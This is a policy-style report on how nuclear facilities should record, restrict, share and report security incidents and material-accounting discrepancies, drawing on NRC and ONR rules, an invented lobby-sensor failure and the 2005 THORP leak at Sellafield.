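Britain's ONR uses "moderate" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In its classification policy, the word describes the most damage that an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE detail could cause, and in its incident guidance it describes an event that significantly weakens key protections. An incident rated moderate may therefore include a SECRET detail, or no details that need marking.

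Severity and sensitivity also add up differently. An undated draft of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors*, a guide for ranking inspection findings, bars inspectors from combining several deficiencies into one finding of greater significance and requires them to rank a finding with many examples by the worst one. That is sensible for severity, but a site that judged sensitivity by the single most sensitive detail would miss the three individually harmless entries that together point to Building 12.

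The two judgements overlap when the incident is itself a leak. The NRC's draft gives unsecured Safeguards Information the lowest rating, Green, unless it belongs to one of five kinds, such as plans that would significantly help an adversary and aren't easily discernible from outside the protected area, or the minimum number of armed responders. For those kinds, inspectors then consider where the material was and for how long.

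A common reporting system should therefore record severity and sensitivity in separate fields, using severity to decide the response and sensitivity to decide who can read which parts of a report. If severity controlled access instead, staff would never see the incidents they could learn most from, while everyone could still read about the four minutes when the camera was blind, because the fault was minor.

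### Two hard cases

Suppose a model of badge reader used at forty sites opens for a copied card. Questions 1 and 2 both point to restricting this detail, and the number of sites makes a leak worse. The NRC's draft includes generic documents whose compromise could affect several facilities among its five more serious kinds. But the security managers at all forty sites need to know about the fault so they can replace the readers.

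The need-to-know principle helps here because it doesn't limit how many people can see the details. All those managers need the full description, and so do the technicians who will replace the badge readers. They can all receive the restricted part if they meet any legal conditions for access. The open part asks staff to challenge anyone without a visible badge, which is sound advice anyway.

It is harder to decide when the restriction should end. After one site corrects a weakness, the other thirty-nine are still vulnerable, so there is a case for waiting until every site has finished. But the restriction would then last as long as the slowest site takes, and secrecy protects less as time passes, since anybody can buy the reader and discover the flaw. A fixed date, known to all the sites from the start, would give the slow ones a reason to hurry, but it would expose any that miss it. On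 balance a fixed date seems better, with extensions only if the owner can name the sites that still have the old readers and say when each will replace them.

The second case puts workers at risk. Suppose a steel shutter can drop across a corridor to delay intruders, and falls fast enough to injure someone underneath. Its position and trigger are details of the protection system. Cleaners and contractors use the corridor, and most have not had a background check.

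The best response protects workers without requiring an explanation. The site could lock the shutter open and post a guard, or close the corridor until engineers have slowed the mechanism. If neither is possible, workers need an instruction, such as never to stop between two painted lines, but they don't need to know what triggers the shutter or how long it would hold up an intruder. People follow an unexplained rule less carefully, and an observant thief may guess what the lines are for. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because a thief can't open the shutter just by knowing it exists.

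The law allows some exceptions, but staff at the scene can't authorise them. Obama's order lets the head of an agency, or someone that person designates, authorise the disclosure of classified information to people who would not normally qualify, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. Agencies must keep the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum, and the information stays classified afterwards. For Safeguards Information, the rule that the NRC quoted in 2003 allowed access outside the listed groups only if the Commission authorised it. A shift supervisor can't wait for either authorisation while someone is standing under the shutter, so the site should agree on the wording of a warning before the equipment goes into service. If no wording can protect the workers without revealing a protected detail, the site should change the equipment.

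## Handling a restricted report from entry to closure

This section uses an invented event to show how a restricted report is handled. Suppose a fuel plant holds enough highly enriched uranium to come under the NRC's recording rule, and has a motion sensor in the lobby of one of its storage areas. At 21.10 on Monday 13 April, an electrician switches off a lighting circuit and leaves it off overnight. The circuit also powers the sensor, whose backup battery is flat. The alarm station shows nothing unusual, because with this model a sensor without power looks the same as one with nobody in front of it. At 06.10 on Tuesday, nine hours after the sensor lost power, a guard walks through the lobby to test it and no alarm sounds.

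### The first entry

The guard phones the shift's security supervisor, who posts another guard in the lobby by 06.25. That is within the time the site's security plan allows, so the plant has to record the failure within 24 hours of discovery but does not have to notify the NRC. The NRC's 2024 guide defines the time of discovery as the moment when a "cognizant individual" notices the problem or hears about it. This is someone whose position, experience or training should let them see that the problem harms security. The guide recommends that sites name these people in their procedures. Whether the guard counts or only the supervisor changes the deadline by just a few minutes here. It would matter more who counts if the electrician had noticed the dead sensor on Monday night and thought it unimportant.

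The guard then makes an entry in the common reporting system. The safest form has fields for a name and phone number, and a yes-or-no question about whether the problem might involve security or nuclear material. If the guard answers yes, the description field disappears, and a cleared colleague calls back or comes over. Jefferson Lab accepts first reports in person, by phone or by email, and its security officer then writes the formal report. Email is a poor choice at a plant with Safeguards Information, because copies spread to inboxes and backups.

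People will sometimes tick the wrong box. For example, an electrician who finds a flat battery may not know that a sensor depends on it. The plant can therefore hold every new entry until a cleared screener has read it. This should take minutes if a screener is on duty. Anyone who sees an immediate danger must phone the control room first, because a warning in a held entry reaches nobody until the screener reads it.

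The restricted part of the report goes on a separate computer. US rules currently let plants store Safeguards Information only on standalone computers, so staff must use one to read or write it. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let them view it from networked computers, as long as the information stayed on a protected system and no copy reached an unapproved machine. This would make split records much easier to keep, but an intruder on the plant's network could then target the protected system.

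### Who reads the restricted part

The same morning, a small panel reads the guard's full account. The panel should include a security manager, a safety engineer and a maintenance planner, all of whom have passed the checks for access.

The safety engineer matters most, because a security manager is unlikely to know that the same model of battery backs up the emergency lights and the radiation monitors. The manager may also create a hazard while closing a security gap, for example by locking a door that people need in a fire. The NRC's 2026 proposal would require plants with Category II material, the middle category, to coordinate their security plans with other site plans and manage any harmful effects on safety.

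Letting one safety engineer, vetted in advance, read restricted reports adds very little risk, although security managers may object that each extra reader adds some. Without the engineer, the security unit would have to judge on its own whether a fault matters to safety. The plant also needs a deputy, so that restricted reports don't wait when the engineer is on holiday.

Britain's regulator, ONR, handles incident notifications in a similar way. Under its procedure (ONR, 2024), the inspector assigned to an incident also names the specialists who should know about it. If a specialist spots a concern that the inspector missed, the incident's category may change. The electrical specialists' listed interests include sensor failures and equipment that fails with no outward sign, so the dead sensor would be relevant to them even though it belongs to the guards.

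Maintenance staff need much less detail. The electrician who replaces the battery has to know where it is, what type to bring and how to do the job safely. He doesn't need to know that the sensor was dead for nine hours or that staff at the alarm station couldn't tell. Because many people can read work orders, his should include only the battery type and an instruction to bring it to the guardroom. A guard then takes him to the lobby and tests the sensor with him after he replaces the battery. He may guess some of the rest, but the plant hasn't written it where others can read it.

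### Splitting the twelve data elements

The investigator finds that the incident happened because the battery had dropped out of the maintenance schedule in January, when the plant moved the schedule to new software. The table shows how the panel might then divide the twelve data elements in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Data element | Open part | Restricted part | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of discovery | April | Tuesday 14 April, 06.10 | The exact time shows when guards test sensors |
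| Time of occurrence | Left blank | Monday 13 April, 21.10 | The nine-hour gap shows how long a fault can last unnoticed |
| Affected equipment | Battery-backed detector; make and model of battery | Sensor number and lobby | Other units need the battery model, and an intruder wants the place |
| Description | A backup battery was flat when the mains supply went off | Full sequence, including what the alarm station could not see | The alarm station's blind spot remains after the battery change |
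| Environmental conditions | Indoors, normal temperature | Lobby unlit overnight | The temperature rules out cold as a cause, while the darkness points to the circuit |
| Root cause | Battery missing from the schedule after a software change | The same, and the sensor does not signal a loss of power | Any unit may have lost items from the schedule |
| Human error | Nobody compared the old and new schedules | The lighting permit did not list the sensor | The permit identifies the circuit and the night |
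| Relevant earlier events | Two flat batteries in emergency lights since January | A flat sensor battery at another store in February, with no wider check | The emergency lights are already in open records |
| Recurring failure | Yes, for this battery model | Yes, second sensor this year | Recurrence is a reason to check, but the number of sensors describes the defences |
| Compensatory measures | Left blank | Guard in the lobby from 06.25 | This shows how the plant covers a gap |
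| Corrective actions | Check every battery in the old schedule | Replace the sensor's battery; change the wiring so that a loss of power raises an alarm | Other units can act on the check |
| Dates of correction | Checks finished by 17 April | Battery replaced 14 April; wiring due 29 May | The wiring date tells an intruder how long he has |

The software may reveal details that the panel has withheld. Many databases automatically stamp each entry with the time, the reporter's department and a serial number. If the open part shows "Security, 14 April, 07.02", the panel has gained little by writing only "April". A number copied from the security unit's log can also reveal how many incidents there have been. Jefferson Lab, for example, numbers its security incidents in order through each year. This is sensible in a restricted log, but the number 26-014 in an open entry would show that there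 had been fourteen that year. The plant should use the common system's number for both parts and hide the automatic fields that the panel has restricted.

The open part of the report can be vague, but it must be true. Writing that the battery came from an emergency light would protect the sensor, but would also put a failure that never happened into the safety statistics. Staff who found out would have good reason to doubt later entries.

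### From ranking to feedback

The panel ranks the event before the plant's daily meeting, so that managers there can assign people to check batteries without discussing the sensor. It should rank this event high because every sensor of that model has the same blind spot, even though the guards covered the lobby promptly. Jefferson Lab allows up to five days for this decision, and staff who are still unsure must use the higher of its two categories until the inquiry is complete. ONR has five categories and keeps incidents in the lowest one to spot trends, even though the inspector takes no further action on them. Restricted events need a similar bottom rank, or staff will lose track of the minor ones.

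Under the 2024 guide, the investigator doesn't have to find the cause within 24 hours. The site can record what it knows, note that it is still looking, and add the cause later. It doesn't have to do a formal root-cause analysis either, only make a good-faith effort to identify the immediate cause or causes. That is a low standard for this event, because the immediate cause is a flat battery, and a plant that stopped there would replace the battery and never discover the gap in the schedule.

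The electrician should give the old battery to the guard and not throw it away, because it is evidence. Jefferson Lab lists failed equipment among the items an inquiry may collect and must then keep under control. If somebody could have drained the battery on purpose, the plant has to consider whether an insider did it, and should let fewer people read the restricted part of the report until it has ruled that out.

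Jefferson Lab also requires at least one corrective action for each cause. The battery checks and the new wiring address two of the causes here. The third, the incomplete lighting permit, is harder to address because electricians everywhere should know that permits may omit equipment, but if they read that in this entry, they will think of Monday's lighting job. The plant can make this point in a routine briefing for electricians a few weeks later.

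At Jefferson Lab, an independent person must confirm that staff have completed each action, for example by interviewing the person responsible or making a spot check. These checks show that the work was done but not that it solved the problem. For the sensor, the checker should cut the power and see whether the alarm station detects the loss. The checker therefore needs access to the restricted part. Otherwise, the security manager will approve his own work and nobody else will know whether the wiring was changed. A cleared manager outside the security unit should also get a monthly list of overdue restricted actions. The open part shouldn't show whether the restricted part has closed, because a reader who saw "still open" in May could infer that a weakness remains.

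Under the present rule, the plant must then keep the record for three years after the last entry or until the licence ends, whichever is later, which usually means the life of the plant. The NRC's 2026 proposal would change "later" to "earlier". Destroying old restricted parts leaves less for a thief to find, but the plant should keep the open parts for longer. Otherwise, staff will mistake a fault that returns every four years for a new one each time.

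The guard's supervisor should tell him the outcome, and can include the new wiring because the guard will be testing it. The plant should still tell a reporter without clearance part of the outcome, for example that it checked 140 batteries because of his report and found eleven flat.

### Counting restricted events

The plant can include restricted events in its trend analysis if they have the same cause codes as other events. The code here might be "missing from maintenance schedule". An analyst who can't read the restricted part can still count the sensor alongside the emergency lights, and several entries with that code suggest a fault in the schedule. Jefferson Lab also looks for patterns in the place, date, type and responsible department of events. A cleared analyst has to do some of this analysis, since the open parts of restricted reports omit exact places and dates.

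A code can reveal the event when the numbers are small. Suppose the plant posts a monthly chart of schedule failures for each unit, and the security unit's figure for April is one. The many people who walked past the guard in the lobby on 14 April can guess that he was there because a piece of security equipment had missed its maintenance. If the figure were four, they couldn't link him to a cause so easily.

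The plant can hide the single event by combining its months into a quarter, or by adding its figures to those of two sister plants. These are invented counts of security failures with the same code:

| | April | May | June | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This plant | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Second plant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Third plant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

Both methods delay the warning. A monthly chart for this plant would show the rise from one to three at the start of June, but a quarterly chart would not appear until July. The monthly total for all three plants also comes out in June, but it would show only a rise from four to six, and a manager might reasonably wait another month to see whether it continues.

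Readers can also undo the pooling by subtraction. If the whole plant had nine schedule failures in April and the charts for the other units add up to eight, the security unit had one. Rolling totals have a similar weakness. Subtracting the January to March total from the February to April total gives April's figure minus January's, so a reader who knows that January was zero can work out April. Fixed quarters are safer, and the plant has to use them in every chart that includes the same events.

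The delay applies only to the open chart and needn't hold up repairs. The cleared analyst sees the monthly figures and can ask other units to check their batteries in June, without giving a number.

The NRC is cautious about small numbers too. According to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), the public can learn that inspectors made security findings at a reactor, but not what they found or how many findings ranked above Green, the lowest level. The agency has been more open about national totals. ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 9 No. 27* reported 138 findings from 242 inspections in one year, including one "greater-than-green". A national count of one is much safer to publish because it doesn't point to any particular plant.

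Pooling figures across companies also requires someone to collect them. The NRC once did this itself. In an early edition of its guide on reporting security events, it told sites to send in a copy of their security log every quarter. It noted that it couldn't judge whether a repeated fault was a wider problem without the reports.

### When protected detail gets into the open system

Sooner or later someone will type sensitive details into the open system. Suppose the guard doesn't tick the box, and the screener misses an entry titled "Lobby sensor dead since ten past nine last night". Deleting the entry later isn't enough, because the database may have already emailed the title to a dozen people and copied it to the overnight backup, and somebody may have printed it for the daily meeting.

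The draft manual on inspection findings from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets two time limits for the more sensitive kinds of Safeguards Information. A site keeps a Green rating if it discovers the information within 7 days of its arrival on the system and starts to identify, contain or purge the copies within 24 hours of discovery. If it misses either limit, the rating rises to White. The manual covers power reactors, but a fuel plant could adopt the same limits. A weekly search of new entries for store names and sensor numbers would just about meet the first one. (The list of search terms shows what the plant wants to hide, so it has to stay off the open system as well.)

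For the guard's entry, the clean-up would involve these steps:

1. Hide the entry and stop any further automatic emails. Nobody should forward the text to ask whether it is sensitive.
2. List the copies, including inboxes, sent mail, shared folders, backups, exported spreadsheets and paper.
3. Purge the electronic copies so that nobody can recover them, and collect and destroy the paper ones.
4. Find out who read the entry, and tell them not to repeat it.
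5. Assume that the weakness is known. The guard may have to stay in the lobby until the new wiring is in place, even though the battery now works.
6. Enter the original event again properly, and record the spill as a separate event.

The last step also matters for regulatory compliance. The NRC decided not to list lost Safeguards Information in the recording rule, but its 2024 guide includes a loss of control over such information, with no sign of theft or compromise, as an example of an event that weakens a security programme. A site must therefore record such a loss within 24 hours.

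Published findings confirm that protected information has been improperly released, but they don't show how often. The NRC reported some cases in 2003. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2012 *Audit of NRC's Protection of Safeguards Information* says that an audit in 2004 found others, in which NRC staff and licensees' representatives had released information to unauthorised people. By 2012 the agency had improved its programme but had no structured process for tracking releases. The 2012 audit recommended a single contact point for reports of releases and a numbering system to count them consistently. A plant could do both cheaply, and would then know whether a new form or a second screener had reduced the number of releases.

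### Empty entries and silent staff

A panel worried about disclosing sensitive details may write open parts that contain only "Security event, see restricted record". Such a stub reveals little, but nobody can learn from it, and it does not meet the recording rule. The panel can check the open part by showing it to an electrician who knows nothing about the event and asking what he would do next. If he has no idea, the panel should add something he can act on, or state that there is no wider lesson. The plant could also count how many restricted events in a year led another unit to inspect its own equipment. If almost none did, either the stubs contain too little information or splitting the records is wasted effort.

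Staff may also stop reporting because they fear blame. Jefferson Lab's plan requires the lab to assign responsibility for an incident to an individual whenever possible, and managers may then issue that person a security infraction. For the more serious category of incident, the closure report must list any earlier incidents the person was responsible for. This policy is reasonable for someone who props open a secure door to save time, but if it also covers honest mistakes, the guard who typed the lobby into the open system has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the seven days may pass before anyone else notices. The plant should promise in advance not to discipline people who promptly report their own slips, because it can't start purging copies it doesn't know about.

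## Reporting discrepancies in nuclear material accounts

When a plant's nuclear material accounts disagree with its stock, staff know the size of the discrepancy but not its cause, which may be a poor measurement, uranium stuck in a pipe, a leak or a theft. Safety staff should hear about a faulty scale, because it could let too much uranium into a vessel, and about leaks and build-ups, because enough enriched uranium or plutonium in the wrong place can start a chain reaction. Theft calls for secrecy, because the thief may be among the people who would normally be told. The plant therefore has to decide whom to tell before it knows the cause.

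### How large a difference matters

Accountants calculate the inventory difference for the period between two stocktakes:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock = inventory difference

For an invented plant that handles highly enriched uranium, with all figures in kilograms of uranium-235, the calculation might be:

500.0 + 120.0 − 118.5 − 501.1 = 0.4 kg

According to the books, the plant should hold 501.5 kg, but the stocktake found 0.4 kg less. The discrepancy is the book figure minus the stocktake figure, so a negative result would mean that the stocktake had found more than expected, which also needs explaining.

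Accountants compare the difference with its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors in the figures are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With standard errors of 0.07 kg for each stocktake and 0.01 kg each for additions and removals, this gives √(0.07² + 0.01² + 0.01² + 0.07²) = 0.10 kg. Errors this small are plausible only if most of the 500 kg sits in sealed containers that staff count but don't remeasure, so that the same value appears in both stocktakes and any error in it cancels out.

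Part 74 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the American thresholds. A plant with Category I material must investigate and report a difference that exceeds both three times its standard error and a fixed amount, which is 300 grams for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 200 grams for plutonium. The invented plant must report its 0.4 kg difference because it is four times the standard error and more than 300 grams. If less accurate instruments raised the standard error to 0.15 kg, the threshold would be 0.45 kg and the plant would not have to report the same shortfall. Plants with low-enriched uranium use a different test, based on a quantity that the NRC sets for each site.

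If the errors follow the usual bell curve, they would produce a difference of four standard errors or more in only about one in 16,000 stocktakes. Staff at the invented plant can therefore be fairly sure that something other than these errors caused the difference, but they can't work out the cause from this calculation. It could even be another kind of measurement problem, such as a scale that has read slightly heavy all year, because the standard error doesn't allow for mistakes nobody has noticed.

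Different people have to look for each cause. Laboratory staff can remeasure samples, and operators can check sumps and flush out equipment. Guards can examine seals and records of who entered the stores. Sometimes the cause becomes clear later, when uranium stuck in a pipe comes out at the next cleaning and produces an unexpected gain, but waiting for that would delay the investigation of a theft or a leak.

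### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. Before separating them, staff weighed and sampled the liquid in suspended "accountancy tanks". One tank swayed during mixing until the pipe that fed it broke. The liquid ran onto the floor of a sealed, heavily shielded cell, where staff found it using a camera on 20 April 2005.

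The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites, investigated and found that about 83,000 litres had leaked. *Culture clubbed*, Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the HSE's report, says the liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium. The leak began before 28 August 2004, so it lasted almost eight months or longer. None of the liquid escaped from the cell, and the HSE found no evidence of harm to workers or the public.

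The operator's board of inquiry examined the accounts in more detail. For each batch of work, or "campaign", THORP compared the material entering in spent fuel with the material it recovered. The normal margin was 0.45% either way. The table combines the accounting results with the plant's instrument readings and sample results. Most of the information comes from a Nuclear Engineering International article about the board's report.

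| Date | In the accounts | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | First campaign shows a discrepancy of 0.59% | A sump sample contains 50 grams of uranium per litre |
| November 2004 | | A sample from a second sump contains 9 grams per litre |
| 15 January 2005 | | The sump level jumps by 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C |
| February 2005 | | The second sump's sample contains about 60 grams per litre |
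| 17 March 2005 | Second campaign shows a discrepancy of 3% | Work continues |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final figures for the first and third campaigns show 3.9% and 9% | Managers decide to trace the sump samples |
| 20 April 2005 | | A camera finds the liquid |

(The magazine doesn't explain why the figure for the first campaign rose from 0.59% to 3.9%.)

Accounting and safeguards staff saw the discrepancies first. The small one in August did not worry them, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a bulletin summarising the board's findings for American sites. An independent check confirmed the 3% figure in March, but staff still blamed the complicated calculation. The safeguards department met on 22 March and sped up the final figures for the other two campaigns. Until those figures arrived, operations managers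 at every level did not know that the accountants were increasingly concerned.

The people running the plant had their own evidence of a leak. The sumps should have contained only dilute acid, so any uranium in them pointed to a leak. Because a computer link was broken, the laboratory had to fax the August sample result, and nobody entered it into the managers' system until after the leak was discovered. Nobody acted on the later samples either. The sump's level gauge had given more than 100 low-level alarms in about eight months and later stuck at a normal reading while the liquid rose.

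The HSE made 55 recommendations. *Culture clubbed* draws lessons about working alarms, proper sampling, careful control of design changes and a willingness to question odd results. Inspectors also issued two formal notices requiring the operator to maintain and test its leak detection and to improve its instructions for sampling sumps and responding to alarms. The published summaries include no recommendation that accountants share their figures with safety staff.

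### Whether closer links would have helped

THORP is an obvious case for bringing accounting and safety staff together, because the accounts exposed a leak that the plant's alarms had missed. Livens and Bodel point out in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that nobody had intended the accounts to monitor the plant. The accounts were meant to show that Britain was meeting its international non-proliferation commitments.

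In March 2005 each group also had a reason to dismiss its own evidence. The accountants could suspect an arithmetic mistake, and the operators were used to an unreliable gauge. Both explanations would have been much harder to believe if somebody had considered the missing 3% together with the uranium found in two samples from a sump that should have had none, and a single meeting might have been enough to do this.

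Sharing the accounts earlier could have shortened the leak, which lasted at least 33 weeks, by only about five weeks, from 17 March to 20 April. Livens and Bodel note that the accounting figures could take over a month to produce after a campaign ended. But the board of inquiry thought that staff might have found the leak seven months earlier if they had followed the procedures for sampling the sump and questioned abnormal results.

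It is also uncertain whether operations managers would have believed the accountants. Everyone the board interviewed thought losses on this scale had to be a paperwork error. Digges (2007) quotes the HSE's finding that staff did not consider a leak credible until the evidence was incontrovertible, even when there were signs in the accounts that something was wrong. In the same article, Peter Kane, a union representative, rejected the claim that workers had failed to report alarms and said that managers had turned them away. If he was right, managers were already ignoring warnings from their own staff and might also have ignored one from another department.

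The operator had also failed to learn from a smaller leak in 1998. That leak led to 28 recommendations, mostly about the sumps, their gauges and sampling, but the operator kept no formal record of how far it had carried them out. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* lists a rigorous system for following corrective actions through to completion among the lessons of the 2005 leak. A corrective action program is meant to provide this, and it might have helped staff notice the second leak without help from the accountants.

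On balance, the THORP case supports a closer link, but as a backup to working leak detection. The accountants thought they had made a mistake and spent a month checking among themselves. The published accounts of the board's findings don't say that anyone withheld the figures for security reasons, so the case doesn't show that secrecy caused the delay.

### When a difference has to be reported

In the United States, 10 CFR 74.11 requires anyone licensed to hold at least one gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium to tell the NRC within an hour of discovering a loss, theft or attempted theft. The one-hour deadline does not apply to inventory differences, which almost every stocktake produces. This is sensible, because the NRC would soon stop paying attention if a plant called about each one.

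The hour begins only when the plant decides that it has lost material, which is a weakness because staff who are convinced that the calculation is wrong may never decide that. The threshold of three standard errors provides some protection, because a plant must report any difference above it, whatever its staff think the cause is.

British operators have more categories to choose from. ONR's *Notification Guidance for Nuclear Safeguards Incidents* (2025) and the equivalent security guidance contain the main ones for missing material.

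| Category | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SG01b | A discrepancy of at least one significant quantity, or an item in the accounts that nobody can find | Immediate |
| SG02 | A suspected loss or gain, including a smaller discrepancy outside the limits that the operator has justified | One day |
| SG03 | Material that may have been lost or seriously delayed in transit | One day |
| SG04 | A leak or other change in containment that could lead to a loss, a gain or unauthorised removal | One day |
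| SG09 | Other significant problems, such as a biased measuring system | One week |
| SC10e | Theft, loss, suspected loss or unauthorised movement of nuclear material | Immediate |

A significant quantity is roughly enough nuclear material to make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The categories overlap because they serve different purposes. The safeguards categories help Britain meet its obligations to the IAEA, while SC10e comes from the domestic security regulations. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, SC10e concerns material that "cannot be accounted for", and a report may also need the radiological code RS13 if the missing amount exceeds a legal limit. The safeguards guidance lists RS13 and another radiological code, RS14, as possible matches for SG02.

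At a British plant, the hypothetical shortfall of 0.4 kg would be far below a significant quantity. If it was outside the operator's justified limits, the operator would have a day to report it under SG02. But under SC10e, a suspected loss of any size must be reported immediately, and the shorter deadline applies. The operator could take the full day only by arguing that it didn't yet suspect a loss. Staff who attribute the shortfall to an arithmetic error would make that argument sincerely, so it is safer to report under both codes and telephone the security inspector at once.

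SG01b is better designed in this respect because it depends on the size of the discrepancy, not on anyone's opinion of the cause. The liquid on the floor at THORP contained about twenty significant quantities of plutonium. Under the present guidance, the operator would probably have had to report the 3% discrepancy as soon as it appeared in March, even though the staff thought it was a mistake. The HSE heard about the leak only on 20 April. A plant could use the same approach internally by fixing the size of discrepancy at which accountants must tell named people in operations and safety, whether or not they believe the figure.

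### Whom to tell before the cause is known

The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, published in 2015 as Nuclear Security Series No. 25-G, advises plants on detecting theft by insiders. It counts many problems as "irregularities", from broken seals and missing labels to statistically significant inventory differences, which it calls material unaccounted for. It also counts cumulative differences over several periods, which could reveal a series of small thefts that each stocktake had missed. Plants should investigate every irregularity and consider whether somebody created it deliberately to disguise a theft.

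If a serious irregularity suggests that someone has removed material, the guide recommends immediately notifying the plant's management, the managers responsible for physical protection and for accounting, and the competent authority, usually the national regulator. It does not list safety or operations managers. This omission is understandable because the guide is about preventing theft and explicitly leaves safety to other publications. But a plant that followed the list literally could spend its first day investigating a theft while the missing liquid leaked from a tank.

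Elsewhere, the guide does advise accounting staff to work with the operations department when a process seems to be out of control, and to use data from flowmeters, tank gauges and cameras. Ideally, designers decide before the plant is built which of these data the accountants will receive. At THORP, such an arrangement could have alerted the people calculating the discrepancy to the August sump sample.

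Laboratory staff, operators and guards can all start their checks on the first day. The IAEA recommends resolving alarms promptly, while people still remember what they did and the material can still be remeasured. It also recommends limiting the movement of people and material in the affected area during a serious investigation. A safety engineer should agree to those limits first, because stopping a process halfway can create hazards.

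Operators asked to look for a leak need to know why it is urgent, but they don't need the full figures. THORP's camera inspection was supposed to take priority over production during the weekend of 16 and 17 April. The operations managers did not know why it was needed and thought it unreasonable to give the shift team all the work, so they postponed it until Monday. It began on Tuesday, and the liquid was found on Wednesday. A better request would have said that material might be leaking inside the cell and that the inspection could not wait, without revealing the size of the discrepancy or the limit it had exceeded.

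The same division suits a split record. The open part can contain an instruction for operators to check a group of tanks for leaks today, and the restricted part can contain the amount missing, its standard error and the fact that guards are examining entry records. If an operator is the thief, the instruction may warn him. This hardly matters at a plant like THORP, since nobody could carry off tonnes of intensely radioactive liquid from a sealed cell. At a plant that keeps highly enriched uranium powder in small containers, the security manager might reasonably send trusted staff to check the equipment first, but should allow only a few hours for this.

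The IAEA's definition of an insider includes people who work in accounting and physical protection. A thief who can alter the records may be able to remove the discrepancy, so someone outside the accounting unit should repeat the calculation from the original measurements.

If the cause is a leak, most of the report can move to the open part, but the size of discrepancy that triggers an investigation should stay restricted. If the investigation finds no definite cause, as often happens, investigators should record what they ruled out and how, so that staff who find a similar discrepancy in the next period don't have to start again.

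### Publishing the differences

Authorities have published inventory differences despite their sensitivity, usually after a delay or as totals over long periods. For many years the NRC published figures for American fuel plants after reviewing them and finishing any related investigation. The delay kept suspects from learning through the report that a plant had noticed a loss, and it let the NRC check the figures before newspapers used them.

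In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a total for a much longer period, putting the inventory difference for its plutonium between 1944 and 1994 at 2.8 tonnes. A fifty-year total gives a thief very little idea of how much missing material a plant would overlook in one stocktake. But it can also mislead the public, because unexpected losses and gains cancel out. A plant that was 5 kg short one year and 5 kg over the next would report a total of zero, even if the two errors were unrelated.

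Britain published yearly figures for individual sites. In February 2005, two months before the discovery of the THORP leak, these showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. Newspapers reported that plutonium was missing, while the operator said the discrepancy existed only on paper. The operator may well have been right, since the figure covered the year to March 2004 and the leak seems to have begun later. But readers could not judge whether it was, and a month later THORP's own staff gave the same explanation for a discrepancy that was real.

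The details of the THORP discrepancies became public through the report of the operator's board of inquiry. The operator at first kept the report secret, and released it partly because so many people had requested it under freedom of information law. Its spokesman attributed the secrecy to a worry that people would be less frank with investigators if the company published the report, not to a risk of theft. The largely uncensored version revealed the discrepancy for each campaign and the normal margin of 0.45%, which closely resembles the kind of alarm limit that the British regulator has since advised operators to withhold.

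Publishing an old difference is usually less risky than publishing the limit. The American rule, which sets the limit at three standard errors, is public, but a thief would need a particular plant's standard error to convert it into grams. The public needs the same number to tell whether 29.6 kg is alarming or ordinary. An operator could instead publish the difference and say only whether it was within the limit. Over time, though, readers could estimate the limit, because it lies between the largest difference described as acceptable and the smallest described as excessive. Publishing the verdict only for several periods together would slow this down, and the regulator, which can see the standard error, could confirm that each verdict was correct.

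## Notifying regulators and sharing lessons with other operators

A regulator needs to hear about a serious security incident within minutes or hours, but the plant may need weeks to work out what happened. American and British rules therefore both require a quick notification and then a fuller report about two months later. The notification can leave out most of the sensitive details, partly because nobody knows them yet. The later report contains nearly all of them, so it needs stronger protection. Other operators usually receive a shorter account that leaves out how the site is protected.

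### The American deadlines

Section 73.1200 of *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) requires sites to telephone the NRC's operations centre about the more serious events. These are the main deadlines for sites, and shipments have similar ones.

| Deadline | What the site reports |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Guards have begun responding to an actual or imminent attack, or officials have warned of one within 12 hours |
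| 1 hour | Someone appears to have stolen nuclear material or caused significant damage, or to have attempted or threatened it; or officials have warned of an attack more than 12 hours away |
| 4 hours | An intruder has entered a protected area or tried to; a guard's weapon is missing; or staff have found a new weakness that could defeat the site's defensive plan |
| 8 hours | A security system has failed in a way that could let someone in, and the site did not put a substitute in place in time |

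The 15-minute deadline starts when the guards begin to respond or the warning arrives, and the other deadlines start when the event is discovered.

The NRC set the deadlines by how much an event matters for security, not by how sensitive its details are. In its 2022 guide, the NRC explains that the shortest deadline lets it quickly alert other sites and the Department of Homeland Security. Attackers might strike several sites on the same day, and a late warning could reach a plant after it has been attacked. The NRC first asked operators to make such calls voluntarily after the terrorist attacks of 2001.

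A site reporting an attack to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to give only its name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or neutralised, all of which the attackers already know. The site can call the local police before notifying the NRC. After the report, the NRC may ask the site to keep a line open, but the site can first finish its other required calls and make the plant safe.

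Plants with low-enriched uranium are mostly exempt from the recording rule but still have to make the one-, four- and eight-hour calls. Such a plant may have to phone the NRC about a broken alarm that its guards failed to cover, but the rule doesn't require it to record one that they covered in time. Unless the plant records these smaller failures in its corrective action program, nobody will be able to find a trend in them.

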